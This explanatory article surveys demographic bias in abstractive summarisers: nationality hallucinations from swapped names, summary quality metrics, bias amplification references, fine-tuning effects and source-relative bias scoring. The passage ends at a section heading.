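# Demographic bias in abstractive summarisation and how summary quality is audited group by group

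## Summarisation, demographic groups and the meaning of bias

In automatic summarisation, a computer program produces a short version of a longer text or set of texts. A summariser shows demographic bias when it represents people differently because of their gender, race, nationality, age or another group membership. It may omit people from some groups more often, portray them differently, or add claims about them that are not in the original.

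In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave a summariser an article that opens, "Jung Lee is a well-known French writer who was born in Paris." It produced, "Jung Lee is one of South Korea's best-known writers." The rest of the article mentions an interest in Confucian culture, but never Korea. The name is the most likely cause, because the same kind of error appeared when the researchers put new names into otherwise unchanged biographies.

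### Copying and rewriting

The text that goes into a summariser is the source. An extractive summary repeats sentences from the source word for word, while an abstractive summary consists of new sentences. An extractive program could have picked an unhelpful sentence about Lee, but it could not have changed his country to South Korea. Extractive summaries can still be biased, since a program that selects tweets can select mostly men's tweets. But an abstractive program can introduce bias in more ways, because it chooses the wording and so can change how a person appears or add details that aren't in the source.

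Those added details come from training. Developers pretrain a language model by having it predict words across an enormous collection of text, and the model learns which words go together, including names and countries. They may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, here news articles paired with summaries. Lee's summariser was BART, a pretrained model fine-tuned on a news collection called XSum. Such a model writes word by word, and each word depends on both the source and the associations learned in training. When the source influences a word too weakly, the model can add a detail from those associations instead. Content that the source does not support is called a hallucination. Ladhak and colleagues found fewer invented nationalities in summaries from PEGASUS, a model that mostly copied runs of words, than in those from BART, which copied less.

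General-purpose language models now summarise well without fine-tuning for the task. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human-written summaries with those from five such models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. On a five-point scale, human raters scored the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than those two models for coherence. This combination is a concern for bias because readers have little reason to check a wrong detail in smooth prose.

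### Scoring a summary

To check whether a summariser works worse for one group than for another, an auditor needs to score the quality of each summary. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) defined a family of scores based on word overlap with a reference summary, usually written by a person. ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference's words that reappear in the machine's summary. ROUGE-2 is the same share for pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

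Lin's example compares the reference "police killed the gunman" with two candidates, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares one word pair with the reference, so they have the same ROUGE-2 score. ROUGE-L separates them, at 0.75 and 0.5, but the second candidate still scores 0.5 despite reversing who killed whom. The Lee summary would score higher, at 0.875 on ROUGE-1, because it contains seven of the eight words in the reference "Jung Lee is one of France's best-known writers".

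*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) replaced exact matches with similarity of meaning. A pretrained model turns each word, in its context, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The score pairs every word in one text with the closest word in the other and averages the closeness, once over the summary's words (precision) and once over the reference's (recall). Given the reference "people like foreign cars", older overlap measures rank "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", the kind of mistake that embeddings are meant to avoid. But embeddings are learned in pretraining, so the score can in principle reflect the same associations as the summariser.

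Human raters can judge several qualities separately. In SummEval, a benchmark of 1,600 news summaries, three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. Because such ratings are slow and expensive to collect, many researchers now use a language model as the judge. The model receives a scoring guide and the summary, usually with the source, and returns a score.

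It is unclear how far that number can be trusted. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, with SummEval's experts on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was between 0.48 and 0.64 on three of the qualities but below zero on fluency for both judges, perhaps partly because the scoring guide asked for clean formatting and SummEval's summaries are all in lower case. Earlier audits cited in the paper found that judges were influenced by the order of the candidates, by style, and by whether the judge had produced the text itself. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that judges are also inconsistent from one run to the next, and that how well they can replace human raters varies greatly with the dataset.

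A good quality score does not guarantee fair treatment. In *Fairness for Whom?*, Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2021) built 15-tweet summaries of the 2016 US election. A summary with twelve pro-Republican tweets and no pro-Democratic ones got a very similar ROUGE-1 score to one with six of each. Auditors can average quality scores for each group. A difference between the averages, or between error rates, is a disparity. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark of language models, distinguishes such gaps in accuracy from social bias, which it defines as "a systematic asymmetry in language choice". A summariser could score equally well on articles about men and women and still describe the women mainly through their families.

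### Whose group?

Lee is one of the people a source describes. For these people, the questions are whether the summary mentions them and what it says about them. Many sources, such as sets of tweets or product reviews, also have many writers, which raises the question of how much of what each group wrote survives in the summary. A summary can fail the writers without failing the people described. For example, a summary of tweets about a male politician can leave out most of what women wrote without misdescribing anybody. In other sources, the Speakers are also the people described, as in the interviews used by Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, where Black and white Americans told their own life stories.

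People who read or rate a summary may not consider it fair even if it fairly represents each group by number of writers. Shandilya and colleagues asked six annotators to judge summaries without knowing the party or gender of the tweets' authors. For tweets about the election, most annotators called the balanced summaries very fair and the lopsided ones very unfair. For tweets about the MeToo movement, their verdicts were unrelated to the split between male and female authors and depended mainly on which opinions appeared. The study was small, with six people and fifty tweets per topic, but the contrast is plausible because a tweet's text often reveals its author's party and less often its author's gender. Raters also belong to demographic groups, which could affect any quality score that depends on their judgements.

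### Amplified compared with what?

People often say that a model "amplifies" bias. The claim needs a reference, and researchers have used different ones.

An early baseline for measuring bias was the training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied a program that labels what people are doing in photographs. Women were the cooks in 66% of the training images of cooking and in 84% of the program's predictions. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, gave a general definition in which a model amplifies bias when it makes certain predictions for some groups at a higher rate than the training-data statistics suggest. By this definition, a model that exactly reproduces the skew in a badly skewed dataset does not amplify bias.

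It is also unclear which training data should be the baseline for measuring bias amplification. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) looked at image captions that mention engineers. 40% of the engineers were female when the caption indicated gender, and 10% when it did not. An image generator that draws 20% female engineers has amplified the skew relative to the first set and reduced it relative to the second. For a summariser, the baseline could also be either the pretraining data or the fine-tuning data.

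*Bias in News Summarization* (Steen and Markert, 2023) compares summaries with their sources to test whether the summariser adds to a skew that was already there. Other studies compare the summary with an ideal, usually equal shares for all groups, although *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lets the user specify any target distribution.

Suppose 70% of the gendered words in a source refer to men, compared with 75% in its summaries. For the training data, we can use Steen and Markert's counts from two news collections, where the male share was 62% in CNN/DailyMail and 74% in XSum.

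| Reference | Men's share in the reference | Men's share in the summaries, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The source | 70% | 5 points higher |
| Training data like XSum | 74% | 1 point higher |
| Training data like CNN/DailyMail | 62% | 13 points higher |
| Equal shares | 50% | 25 points higher |

The summaries are the same in every row. If men had made up 80% of the training data, one could even report that the summariser had reduced the bias. The 25-point gap in the last row looks the most alarming, but it is the least informative about the summariser because 20 of those points were already in the source. The source is the natural reference for auditing a summariser. Unless another reference is named, bias amplification means a larger group skew in the summaries than in the source.

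### Equal shares or faithfulness to the source

Measuring amplification against the source leaves open what a summariser ought to do. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* measured bias as distance from a uniform distribution, in which a text mentions all groups equally often, though its metrics allow other references. Shandilya and colleagues trace the demand for equality to the principle of justice that undeserved inequalities, such as those of birth, call for redress. A practical argument is that news coverage is not impartial. If men dominate it because editors prefer to write about men, a faithful summary passes that preference on. The preference may also return in later models. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes a loop in which biased outputs shape people's decisions, and the results enter the text on which developers train the next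 model.

Steen and Markert argue against requiring equal shares. A summariser that had to deliver them would have to counteract any skew in the source, which conflicts with representing the source faithfully and would probably make the summaries less useful. They ask instead that the summariser add no skew of its own. If a man and a woman are equally prominent in an article, both should have the same chance of being mentioned, and a summariser that fails this has inclusion bias. An equal-shares test can also attribute the source's skew to the summariser. A program that copied sentences at random from the 70%-male source would fail the test without favouring men, because its summaries would also be about 70% male. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues likewise use proportional shares in their experiments, arguing that a summary should compress the source but keep its distribution.

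Shandilya and colleagues' survey can't be used to choose between equal and proportional shares. Its tweet sets were balanced (17 pro-Republican and 17 pro-Democratic tweets, and 25 each by men and women), so the two were practically the same.

For a single article about named people, faithfulness seems the better requirement. An equal-shares summary of a report on a men's football match would have to give prominence to women the article barely mentions, or invent women who are not in it. The case for equal shares is stronger when the source is a collection of opinions, because its proportions partly reflect who happened to post. If ninety men and ten women review a drug and the women report a different side effect, a tenth of the summary may be too little space for that side effect. Steen and Markert do not claim that their definitions are universal.

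### Harms

If people follow the news through automatic summaries, a group whose members are often left out becomes less visible. Steen and Markert count this as an allocative harm, one that deprives people of a resource. *LLMs Do Not See Age* (2025), a study of medical summaries, instead classifies such exclusion, along with misrepresentation, as representational bias.

A summary can also include people but stereotype them. One man in Subbiah and colleagues' interviews described early academic success and then a slide into addiction that he connected with his family. The summary presented his entire life as revolving around addiction. A Black interviewee spoke of growing up with little positive contact with white people, and a model summarised this as "hatred for white people". Counting who is mentioned would not catch either error. Two cases cannot establish that such errors affect one group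 more than others, which would require comparing many summaries, but they show that a single sentence can seriously distort someone's account of themselves.

The remaining harm comes from the decisions readers make using biased summaries. *LLMs Do Not See Age* examines summaries of medical research that omit or distort the ages of the patients studied. A doctor who reads only the summary could apply a finding from young adults to an eighty-year-old. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* reports hiring experiments in which people who worked with a moderately biased system mirrored its racial preferences almost exactly. This evidence is indirect, because the experiments concerned a system's preferences among candidates, not summaries. But a summary of a job application may be harder to resist than a stated preference, because it can influence the reader without recommending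 anything.

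## How associations from training data enter summaries

BART changed Jung Lee's nationality from French in the source text to South Korean in its summary. For this kind of error to occur, a model has to learn from its pretraining text to associate names like Lee with Korea, the association has to survive fine-tuning, and it then has to outweigh the source text. Researchers have studied each step, but mostly in different models.

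### Learning an association

Some pairs of words appear together in pretraining text far more often than others. A common measure of this is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability of finding the two words together, and p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of finding each word. PMI is zero if the words occur together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they occur together more often.

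In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether such counts predict a model's stereotypes. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one term, such as one calling Italians lazy and another calling them diligent. For each pair, they calculated how much more strongly the pretraining text linked the stereotyped words, and how often the model preferred the stereotyped sentence. They studied OLMo 2 and Pythia, whose developers have published the training text and many intermediate versions of the models. The two measures were unrelated before training, but showed a consistent positive correlation from about 2,000 training steps onwards, even after the researchers allowed for word frequency and sentence length. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes grew fastest in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was also acquiring basic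 language skills.

Later training changed little. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, strengthened stereotypes about professions by 14% in OLMo 2 and weakened them by 9% in Llama 3.2. Removing Reddit posts from the pretraining text also had mixed effects. Gender scores moved closer to neutral on both of the study's benchmarks, but race scores moved in opposite directions. This evidence is correlational, and none of the models was tested on summarisation. But it suggests that the associations come from ordinary patterns in the text, which a model learns along with the language.

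### Biographies with swapped names

To test how such associations affect summaries, Ladhak and colleagues collected the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies of more than nine thousand people from fifteen countries. They then replaced each person's name with the name of someone from another country and left the rest unchanged. In one biography, the French sprinter Antoine Richard became Naoki Tsukahara but remained a former athlete from France and a five-time French champion. BART's summary contained the claim that Tsukahara "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother," although neither Tokyo nor any parents appear in the source.

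The researchers counted a nationality hallucination whenever a summary gave the nationality associated with the inserted name instead of the one stated in the source. They tested 400 altered biographies for each pair of countries. BART made this error in 27.1% of summaries with Asian names, 13.1% with European names, 3.7% with African names and 2.8% with names from the Americas. Within Asia, the rate was around a third for Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese names, and about half that for Chinese names.

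The error rate depended on the biography as well as the name. When the researchers put a French name in a Japanese person's biography, 51% of summaries described the person as French, compared with 5% for an American's biography. For European names in general, the error rate was 21% in Asian or African biographies and 6% in American or European ones. The 13.1% rate for European names therefore depends partly on which biographies the researchers combined them with.

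The definition also affects the comparison between regions, because it only counts errors that match the name's own country. If a Cuban name had led BART to write "Mexican", the summary would not have counted. Cuban and Tanzanian names had rates of almost zero. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) found that when a language model guessed the wrong nationality for a name, it still had the right region 86% of the time. Some other errors crossed regions, such as taking the Cameroonian name Francis Zé for French. The low rates for Africa and the Americas may therefore partly reflect names that several countries share, and may not mean that BART followed those sources more faithfully.

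Ladhak and colleagues suggest a similar possible cause. Korean and Vietnamese are each associated mainly with one country, while Swahili is a national language in both Kenya and Tanzania. Alternatively, Asian names may be easier to recognise from their spelling, or the pretraining text may describe Asian people in a way that ties them more closely to their origins. The study did not test these explanations against each other.

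### Measuring the association directly

If associations cause the errors, a model should make more of them for names that it links strongly to one country. Ladhak and colleagues measured these links by giving the pretrained models the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of [MASK]" and scoring each country as a replacement for [MASK]. They counted a prediction as correct if the name's own country scored highest. Other wordings of the sentence gave similar results.

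| Names from | BART: correct guesses | BART: hallucinations | PEGASUS: correct guesses | PEGASUS: hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 14.3% | 2.8% | 12.3% | 0.6% |
| Europe | 54.5% | 13.1% | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| Asia | 71.2% | 27.1% | 44.0% | 4.6% |
| Africa | 35.3% | 3.7% | 15.7% | 1.6% |

Across countries, the rank correlation between correct guesses and hallucinations was roughly 0.8 for both models, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the countries identically. It was 0.91 and 0.94 for versions of BART fine-tuned on two other news collections. The relationship is strong but far from proportional, since BART recognised African names about two and a half times as often as names from the Americas, yet its hallucination rate for them was only 1.3 times as high.

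Knowing that Tsukahara is usually a Japanese name could help a model translate a text or answer a question. The association becomes a problem when it leads the model to contradict its source.

A pretrained model's bias (its intrinsic bias) rarely matches its errors on a later task this closely. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies of fine-tuned models, most of which found little or no relationship between the two. One explanation is that those studies measured the two kinds of bias in incompatible ways, such as preferences between sentences at one stage and errors in resolving pronouns at the other. In the biography study, both measurements concern how strongly the model associates a name with one country, which may be why the relationship was so clear.

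Sivakumar and colleagues studied four models that they prompted instead of fine-tuning. They measured how much more often each model linked an occupation to "he" than to "she", with and without a task prompt. Across occupations, the correlation between the two results was at least 0.94. This is partly to be expected, since the model and the test sentences were the same both times. For nationality stereotypes in question answering, the correlation could be as low as 0.42. An auditor therefore can't rely on a test of the underlying model to predict which groups its summaries will misdescribe.

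Correlations also can't establish whether the association causes the error. Researchers can test this by changing the association inside the model. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, asked OLMo-7B-Instruct to invent patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. It made 98% of them women, compared with about 64% in US studies of real patients. The researchers then took the model's internal activity for the word "Male" in the sentence "The patient is Male", amplified it, and inserted it in one middle layer at the point where the model processes the name of the disease. With enough amplification, every invented patient was a man, and the text remained fluent. Race was harder to change because the information was spread over more layers. This is good evidence that a stored association can determine what a model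 writes about a person, but the model had no source text, so the experiment didn't test whether the association could override one. The same experiment on names in a summariser would be more informative.

### Memorised people or a general pattern?

BART might have described Tsukahara as Japanese because it had memorised facts about him, rather than because it generally associates Japanese names with Japan. All the names came from Wikipedia, which is typically included in the training data of models like BART. Ladhak and colleagues argue that memorisation would have produced high rates for every nationality. When they repeated the test with names from another source, the rates were 26% for Chinese names and 32% for Vietnamese names, but only 4% for German names and 2% for French ones.

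This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the Asian rates as a whole, but the results vary by country. French names from Wikipedia had averaged about 18% and German ones about 12%, so most of the European errors disappeared with the new names. Memorisation could account for a good part of those errors, unless the new European names were just harder to recognise. The rate for Japanese names fell from about 33% to 19%, while the rate for Chinese names rose from 16% to 26%. The Vietnamese results are identical in both experiments for every country whose biographies the researchers used, probably because both experiments used the same Vietnamese names, so the check depends on the Chinese and Japanese names.

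### What fine-tuning changes

PEGASUS made far fewer errors than BART, perhaps because it copied more of the source, in runs of more than eight words compared with about two for BART. Its ROUGE-L score was also slightly better, at 38.3 against BART's 36.4. But PEGASUS had weaker associations between names and countries to begin with, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference in errors came from copying.

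The fine-tuning data also affects how often models hallucinate. Both models had learned to summarise from XSum, which treats the opening sentence of a BBC article as the summary and the rest as the source. That sentence often contains facts that are missing from the rest, so a model trained on such pairs learns to add details that are not in the source. When Ladhak and colleagues fine-tuned BART on articles from CNN/DailyMail or the New York Times instead, the hallucination rates fell to single digits. The remaining errors followed the pretrained model's associations even more closely, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.94.

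Developers can also choose how much of the model to change. Standard fine-tuning updates all of a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Adapter tuning leaves them unchanged and trains small additional layers. Developers can also update only the last layer. Adapters cut BART's overall hallucination rate from 12.9% to 6.7%, while ROUGE-L fell only slightly, from 36.4 to 35.1. The summaries also copied slightly less from the source than before, so copying can't be the only way to reduce these errors. Last-layer tuning cut the rate to 4.6%, but the summaries copied more than twice as much and ROUGE-L fell to 32.6.

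A plausible reason is that fine-tuning on XSum trains BART to add details, and that a model with fewer adjustable parameters learns this behaviour less thoroughly. The study did not test this.

Ladhak and colleagues conclude that these methods reduce the number of errors but do not change how the errors are distributed across countries and regions. The ratios between regions, calculated here from their results, support only part of that conclusion.

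| BART tuned by | Overall | Americas | Europe | Asia | Africa | Asia ÷ Europe | Asia ÷ Americas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 12.9% | 2.8% | 13.1% | 27.1% | 3.7% | 2.1 | 9.6 |
| Adapters | 6.7% | 2.1% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 1.4% | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| Last layer | 4.6% | 0.7% | 3.0% | 11.6% | 1.0% | 3.8 | 16.3 |

Asian names always have the highest error rate and European names the second highest, but the ratio between the two varies a lot. Adapters reduced errors by more than half for Asian names and by 38% for European names, so the ratio shrank. Last-layer tuning reduced errors by 57% for Asian names and by 77% for European names, so the ratio nearly doubled.

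Last-layer tuning has the lowest overall error rate, but almost all of its advantage over adapters is on names from outside Asia. The gap between Asian and European names is 8.5 percentage points with last-layer tuning and 4.6 with adapters.

### Political opinions

In *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024) studied bias towards the writers of a source, rather than errors about the people in it, such as wrong nationalities. They tested whether fine-tuning changes how much of each political side's opinion survives in a summary. They had nine versions of BART, T5 and GPT-2 summarise sets of 20 political tweets. Of these sets, 100 were balanced, 100 were three-quarters left-leaning and 100 were three-quarters right-leaning. They used GPT-3.5 to split the summaries into single claims and a classifier, which was 92% accurate on tweets, to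 label each claim as left or right.

Their bias score compares the difference between left and right in the source with the difference in the summary:

score = [ (source left − source right) − (summary left − summary right) ] / 2

Because the two shares add up to one, the score simplifies to the left's share of the source minus its share of the summary. A score of −0.29 on a balanced source means 79% of the summary leaned left.

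That was the score of BART Large after standard fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning it had been −0.02, and with adapters only −0.05. The change was just as large for right-leaning sources, in which a quarter of the tweets leaned left. The left's share of the summary was 48% before fine-tuning, 72% after standard fine-tuning and 44% with adapters. The scores before fine-tuning may be low partly because BART copied from its input, since it was pretrained to reconstruct damaged text.

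Tuning fewer parameters usually reduced bias. On balanced sources, adapters gave a smaller bias than standard fine-tuning in eight of the nine models, though the difference was negligible for T5 Large. The exception was T5 Small, which scored −0.35 with adapters and −0.19 with standard fine-tuning. Last-layer tuning gave a smaller bias than standard fine-tuning in all nine models, but only barely in two. Prefix tuning, which trains a set of additional inputs to each layer, gave a smaller bias in five models and gave T5 Large the worst score of all, −0.49.

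The advantage of adapters mostly vanished when Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on tweets about a single topic. Adapters then produced less bias than standard fine-tuning in five of nine models for COVID-19 and four of nine for elections. The researchers conclude that methods that tune few parameters need diverse training data. The results for BART fit that conclusion, since its adapter versions became more biased when trained on a single topic. But the difference also narrowed because standard fine-tuning became less biased in most models. The single-topic sets were also smaller, so the amount of training data changed along with its diversity.

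A classifier that must label every claim left or right could itself be biased and make all the models look left-leaning. Such a bias would affect every tuning method in roughly the same way, so the comparisons between methods are more reliable than the scores themselves.

The two studies agree that BART is less biased when developers tune fewer of its parameters, and that the direction of the bias mostly follows the pretrained model. Huang and colleagues also claim that the distribution of bias across models mainly reflects the models' intrinsic bias, but their own scores for balanced sources do not support this. T5 Base had the largest bias before fine-tuning and one of the smallest after standard fine-tuning, while BART Large went from near zero to the largest. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is only about 0.1. A test of the pretrained model may therefore show which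 side a summariser will favour, but not how strongly.

In a follow-up study, *Less Is More?*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) pruned Llama 3, Gemma and TinyLlama, removing up to 40% of their parameters to reduce the compute needed to run them. Opinion summaries generally became less fair as the researchers removed more parameters. Earlier research had found that pruning reduces hallucinations by making models rely more on the source, so a change that makes summaries more faithful does not necessarily make them represent opinions more evenly.

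### Newer models

Developers now mostly prompt models much larger than BART and PEGASUS, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the swapped-biography test on any of these larger models. The closest evidence comes from studies of other tasks and other kinds of bias.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations*, tested whether seven models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o-mini, misread passages that contradict a stereotype. In one passage, a neighbour with post-traumatic stress disorder has to calm a neighbour with wavy hair, who is close to breaking a table. The model must say who reacted violently. In a matching version, the two neighbours swap roles. Across five kinds of stereotype, the models made significantly more errors on the version that contradicted the stereotype in 32 of 35 comparisons. GPT-4o-mini accounted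 for two of the three exceptions, on age and gender, and had an error rate below 6%. This is the same kind of failure as BART's, in which the output follows an association instead of what the text explicitly says. But these were multiple-choice questions about deliberately confusing passages, and associations may affect summaries of ordinary articles less.

*NameBERT* (2026), however, found little sign of nationality bias in the names GPT-4o invents. It examined GPT-4o's answers to 1,041 factual questions whose correct answer is a person's name. Two-thirds of the answers were wrong, but the mix of nationalities among the wrong names largely matched the mix among the right ones. GPT-4o did not, for example, systematically replace Japanese names with English ones. This is reassuring about the names a model invents, but it is weak evidence about what a model would write about a person whose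 name is in the source.

The newer evidence on summaries themselves concerns gender. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui et al., 2025) applied Steen and Markert's tests for inclusion bias and hallucination bias to eight models. On a scale where 1 is fairest, the small LLaMA 3B scored 0.75, Claude 4 0.43 and GPT-4.1 0.30, so a more capable model is evidently not always a fairer summariser. Other audits have found that the names summarisers invent are mostly male, and that Apple's summaries resolve ambiguous pronouns according to stereotype.

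Current models probably make far fewer nationality errors than BART, whose error rate for Asian names was 27%, because they follow sources more closely than a model trained on XSum. Whether the remaining errors still occur mainly with Asian names is unknown.

### Training on generated text

If biased summaries end up in the training text of later models, the bias could grow with each generation. No published study seems to have tested this with summaries, but Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested it with biographies in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies, trained it on them, and repeated the process for five rounds. After each round, they measured how much the model's success at identifying a person's profession depended on the person's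 gender.

In one version, the model continued from the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of real biographies. The gender gap score rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over the five rounds. Female-dominated professions such as nursing and male-dominated ones such as software engineering moved further in opposite directions. In a second version, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples. The gap rose to 18.8 by the second round and then fell to 13.5, while accuracy dropped from 80% to 72%. The gap may therefore have narrowed only because the model was getting worse for everyone.

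The researchers also restarted from the same earlier model in each round, so that only the generated text carried over. With continued biographies, the gap jumped to 17.5 in the first round and was 17.9 in the fifth. Generated text increased the bias here, but most of the increase came in the first round instead of compounding. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) likewise found that models fine-tuned on a mixture of real and generated data can inherit the generating model's biases.

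Summaries might behave differently from the biographies, which were made up after the first few words. A summary is constrained by its source, which could slow any growth in the skew. But if a model were trained on generated summaries without their sources, nothing in those summaries would show that Naoki Tsukahara of Tokyo should have been described as French.

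## Separating the summariser's bias from the source's

Summaries may mention mostly men because the source articles do. To find out what the summariser added, an auditor has to subtract the source's contribution, which is difficult because men and women tend to appear in different kinds of news stories. Steen and Markert showed that a simple subtraction can fail badly, then built a collection of articles in which a person's gender is unrelated to the story.

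### Gender and topic

The simplest tool for measuring gender balance is a word list. Steen and Markert used the one from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, which has twenty pairs of words, such as "he" and "she" or "nephew" and "niece". (One female entry is "femen", probably a mistake for "females", but they kept it so that their results would be comparable.) The male shares given earlier, 62% for CNN/DailyMail and 74% for XSum, come from counting these words.

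An auditor could allow for this skew by comparing the gender ratio in the summaries with the ratio in the articles instead of an even split. But articles with many female words also differ in subject. "League", "season" and "club" were significantly more common in articles with more male words, and "husband" in those with more female words. In XSum, brackets were also typical of articles with more male words, because sports reports use them for results. Female words made up 14% of the gendered words in sports articles. In articles about families, they made up 49% in CNN/DailyMail and 36% in XSum.

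If source texts about men and women cover different topics, a summariser that treats topics differently will appear to treat men and women differently. A summariser can also look neutral overall while favouring men in some topics and women in others.

### A sexist summariser that scores well

To turn word counts into a bias score, Steen and Markert first calculate each group's share of the gendered words in the summaries:

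P_obs(g) = count of group g's words ÷ count of all groups' words

They then measure how far these shares are from a reference, using the total variation distance:

score = ½ · Σ_g | P_obs(g) − P_ref(g) |

With two groups, this is the difference in the male share, so a rise from 70% to 75% scores 0.05. The reference can be equal shares, as in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, or the shares in the source.

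Steen and Markert tried both references on four simple programs that copy sentences from the article. Random picks three sentences at random, and Lead takes the first three. Topic also picks at random, but takes six sentences from a sports article, one from a family article and three from any other. Sexist picks the three sentences with the most male words from a sports article, the three with the most female words from a family article, and random sentences from any other.

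Only Sexist takes any account of gender. The male shares in this table are calculated here from the scores.

| Program | CNN/DailyMail: male share | Score against equal shares | Score against source | XSum: male share | Score against equal shares | Score against source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 65% | 0.15 | 0.02 | 74% | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Lead | 62% | 0.12 | 0.00 | 73% | 0.23 | 0.00 |
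| Topic | 76% | 0.26 | 0.14 | 79% | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Sexist | 52% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Sexist is the least biased of the four in both collections when measured against equal shares. In sports articles, 14% of the gendered words are female, so the program can't reduce their share by much. In family articles, it can raise their share a great deal. Overall, this increases the share of female words, bringing it closer to 50%.

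Using the source as the reference corrects the scores for Random and Lead, which fall to almost zero, but Topic still scores worse than Sexist. The score for Sexist is also misleading because it reflects a shift towards women. A reader who saw only the totals might conclude that the program slightly favours women, when it actually selects the most female sentences about family life and the most male ones about sport.

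An auditor could catch this particular program by comparing sports summaries only with sports articles and family summaries only with family articles, but would need to know in advance which topics to separate. For the same reason, Steen and Markert decided against selecting a balanced subset of existing articles.

They attribute Topic's high score to the correlation between topic and gender in the articles, and do not count it as bias in the program. This follows from their definition, since a man and a woman in the same sports article have the same chance of appearing in the summary. The distinction matters less to readers, because women still become less visible. Men account for 76% of the gendered words in Topic's summaries of CNN/DailyMail, compared with 62% in the articles. The remedy would be different, because a developer would have to change how much space each topic gets.

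### Amplification in image labelling

Researchers who study image labelling met a similar problem earlier. Zhao and colleagues defined the bias of a label o, such as "cooking", towards a group g as the group's share of the images with that label:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) ÷ Σ_g′ c(o, g′)

Here c(o, g) is the number of images with both the label and the group. A label counts as biased towards a group if the group's share in the training data, b\*, is above an equal share, which is one half for two genders. The amplification is the average increase from the training data to the program's predictions, b̃:

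mean amplification = (1 ÷ number of labels) · Σ [ b̃(o, g) − b\*(o, g) ], summed over the biased pairs

For women and cooking, the increase was 0.84 − 0.66 = 0.18. The average increase was 0.050 for activities and 0.036 for objects. For activities in which one gender had more than 70% of the training images, it was 0.072.

*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) identifies three faults in this measure. One is that it counts only the groups that are over-represented for a label, so it misses changes in the others. Another is that it doesn't account for how common each group is overall. In one of the datasets, 56% of the images with an oven showed men, so the measure counted ovens as associated with men. But the dataset had about 2.5 times as many men as women, so relative to their overall numbers, ovens were associated with women. The program strengthened that association,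 yet the measure recorded a reduction in bias of 0.10. Judging a summariser against equal shares when its sources are mostly about men is the same mistake.

The third fault is that the measure mixes two kinds of error. Men's share of the images labelled with a keyboard rose from 70% to 83%. This could have happened because the program predicted keyboards too often in images of men, or because it predicted men too often in images of keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky checked both possibilities and found that the fault was in the gender predictions. The program predicted keyboards less often than it should have in images of men, but it labelled the person as a man in 78% of the images that contained keyboards, when the true figure was 70%.

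Their own measure keeps the two directions apart. For a group a and a task label t, the change is one of these:

group to task: Δ = P(predicted t | a) − P(t | a)

task to group: Δ = P(predicted a | t) − P(a | t)

The metric counts Δ as positive amplification if group a and label t occur together more often than chance would predict, and reverses its sign if they occur together less often. It then averages over all pairs of groups and labels.

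Summarisers can make errors in both directions too. Inclusion bias resembles the first, since a person's gender affects how the summariser treats that person. Hallucination bias is closer to the second, since the topic of a story can affect the gender of a person the summariser invents. For example, it might add a male politician when summarising a story about politics.

But these measures don't transfer easily to summaries, because they rely on a correct answer. A program that labels every photograph correctly has zero amplification, whereas an article has no single correct summary, and a summariser has to leave most of the article out. Wang and Russakovsky showed how much the choice of reference matters when there is no single correct answer, using a language model that fills in blanks in sentences about occupations. In the task-to-group direction, the same outputs had an amplification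 of 0.137 compared with equal use of "he" and "she", 0.037 compared with Wikipedia, and −0.125 compared with US employment statistics.

### Two collections with random genders

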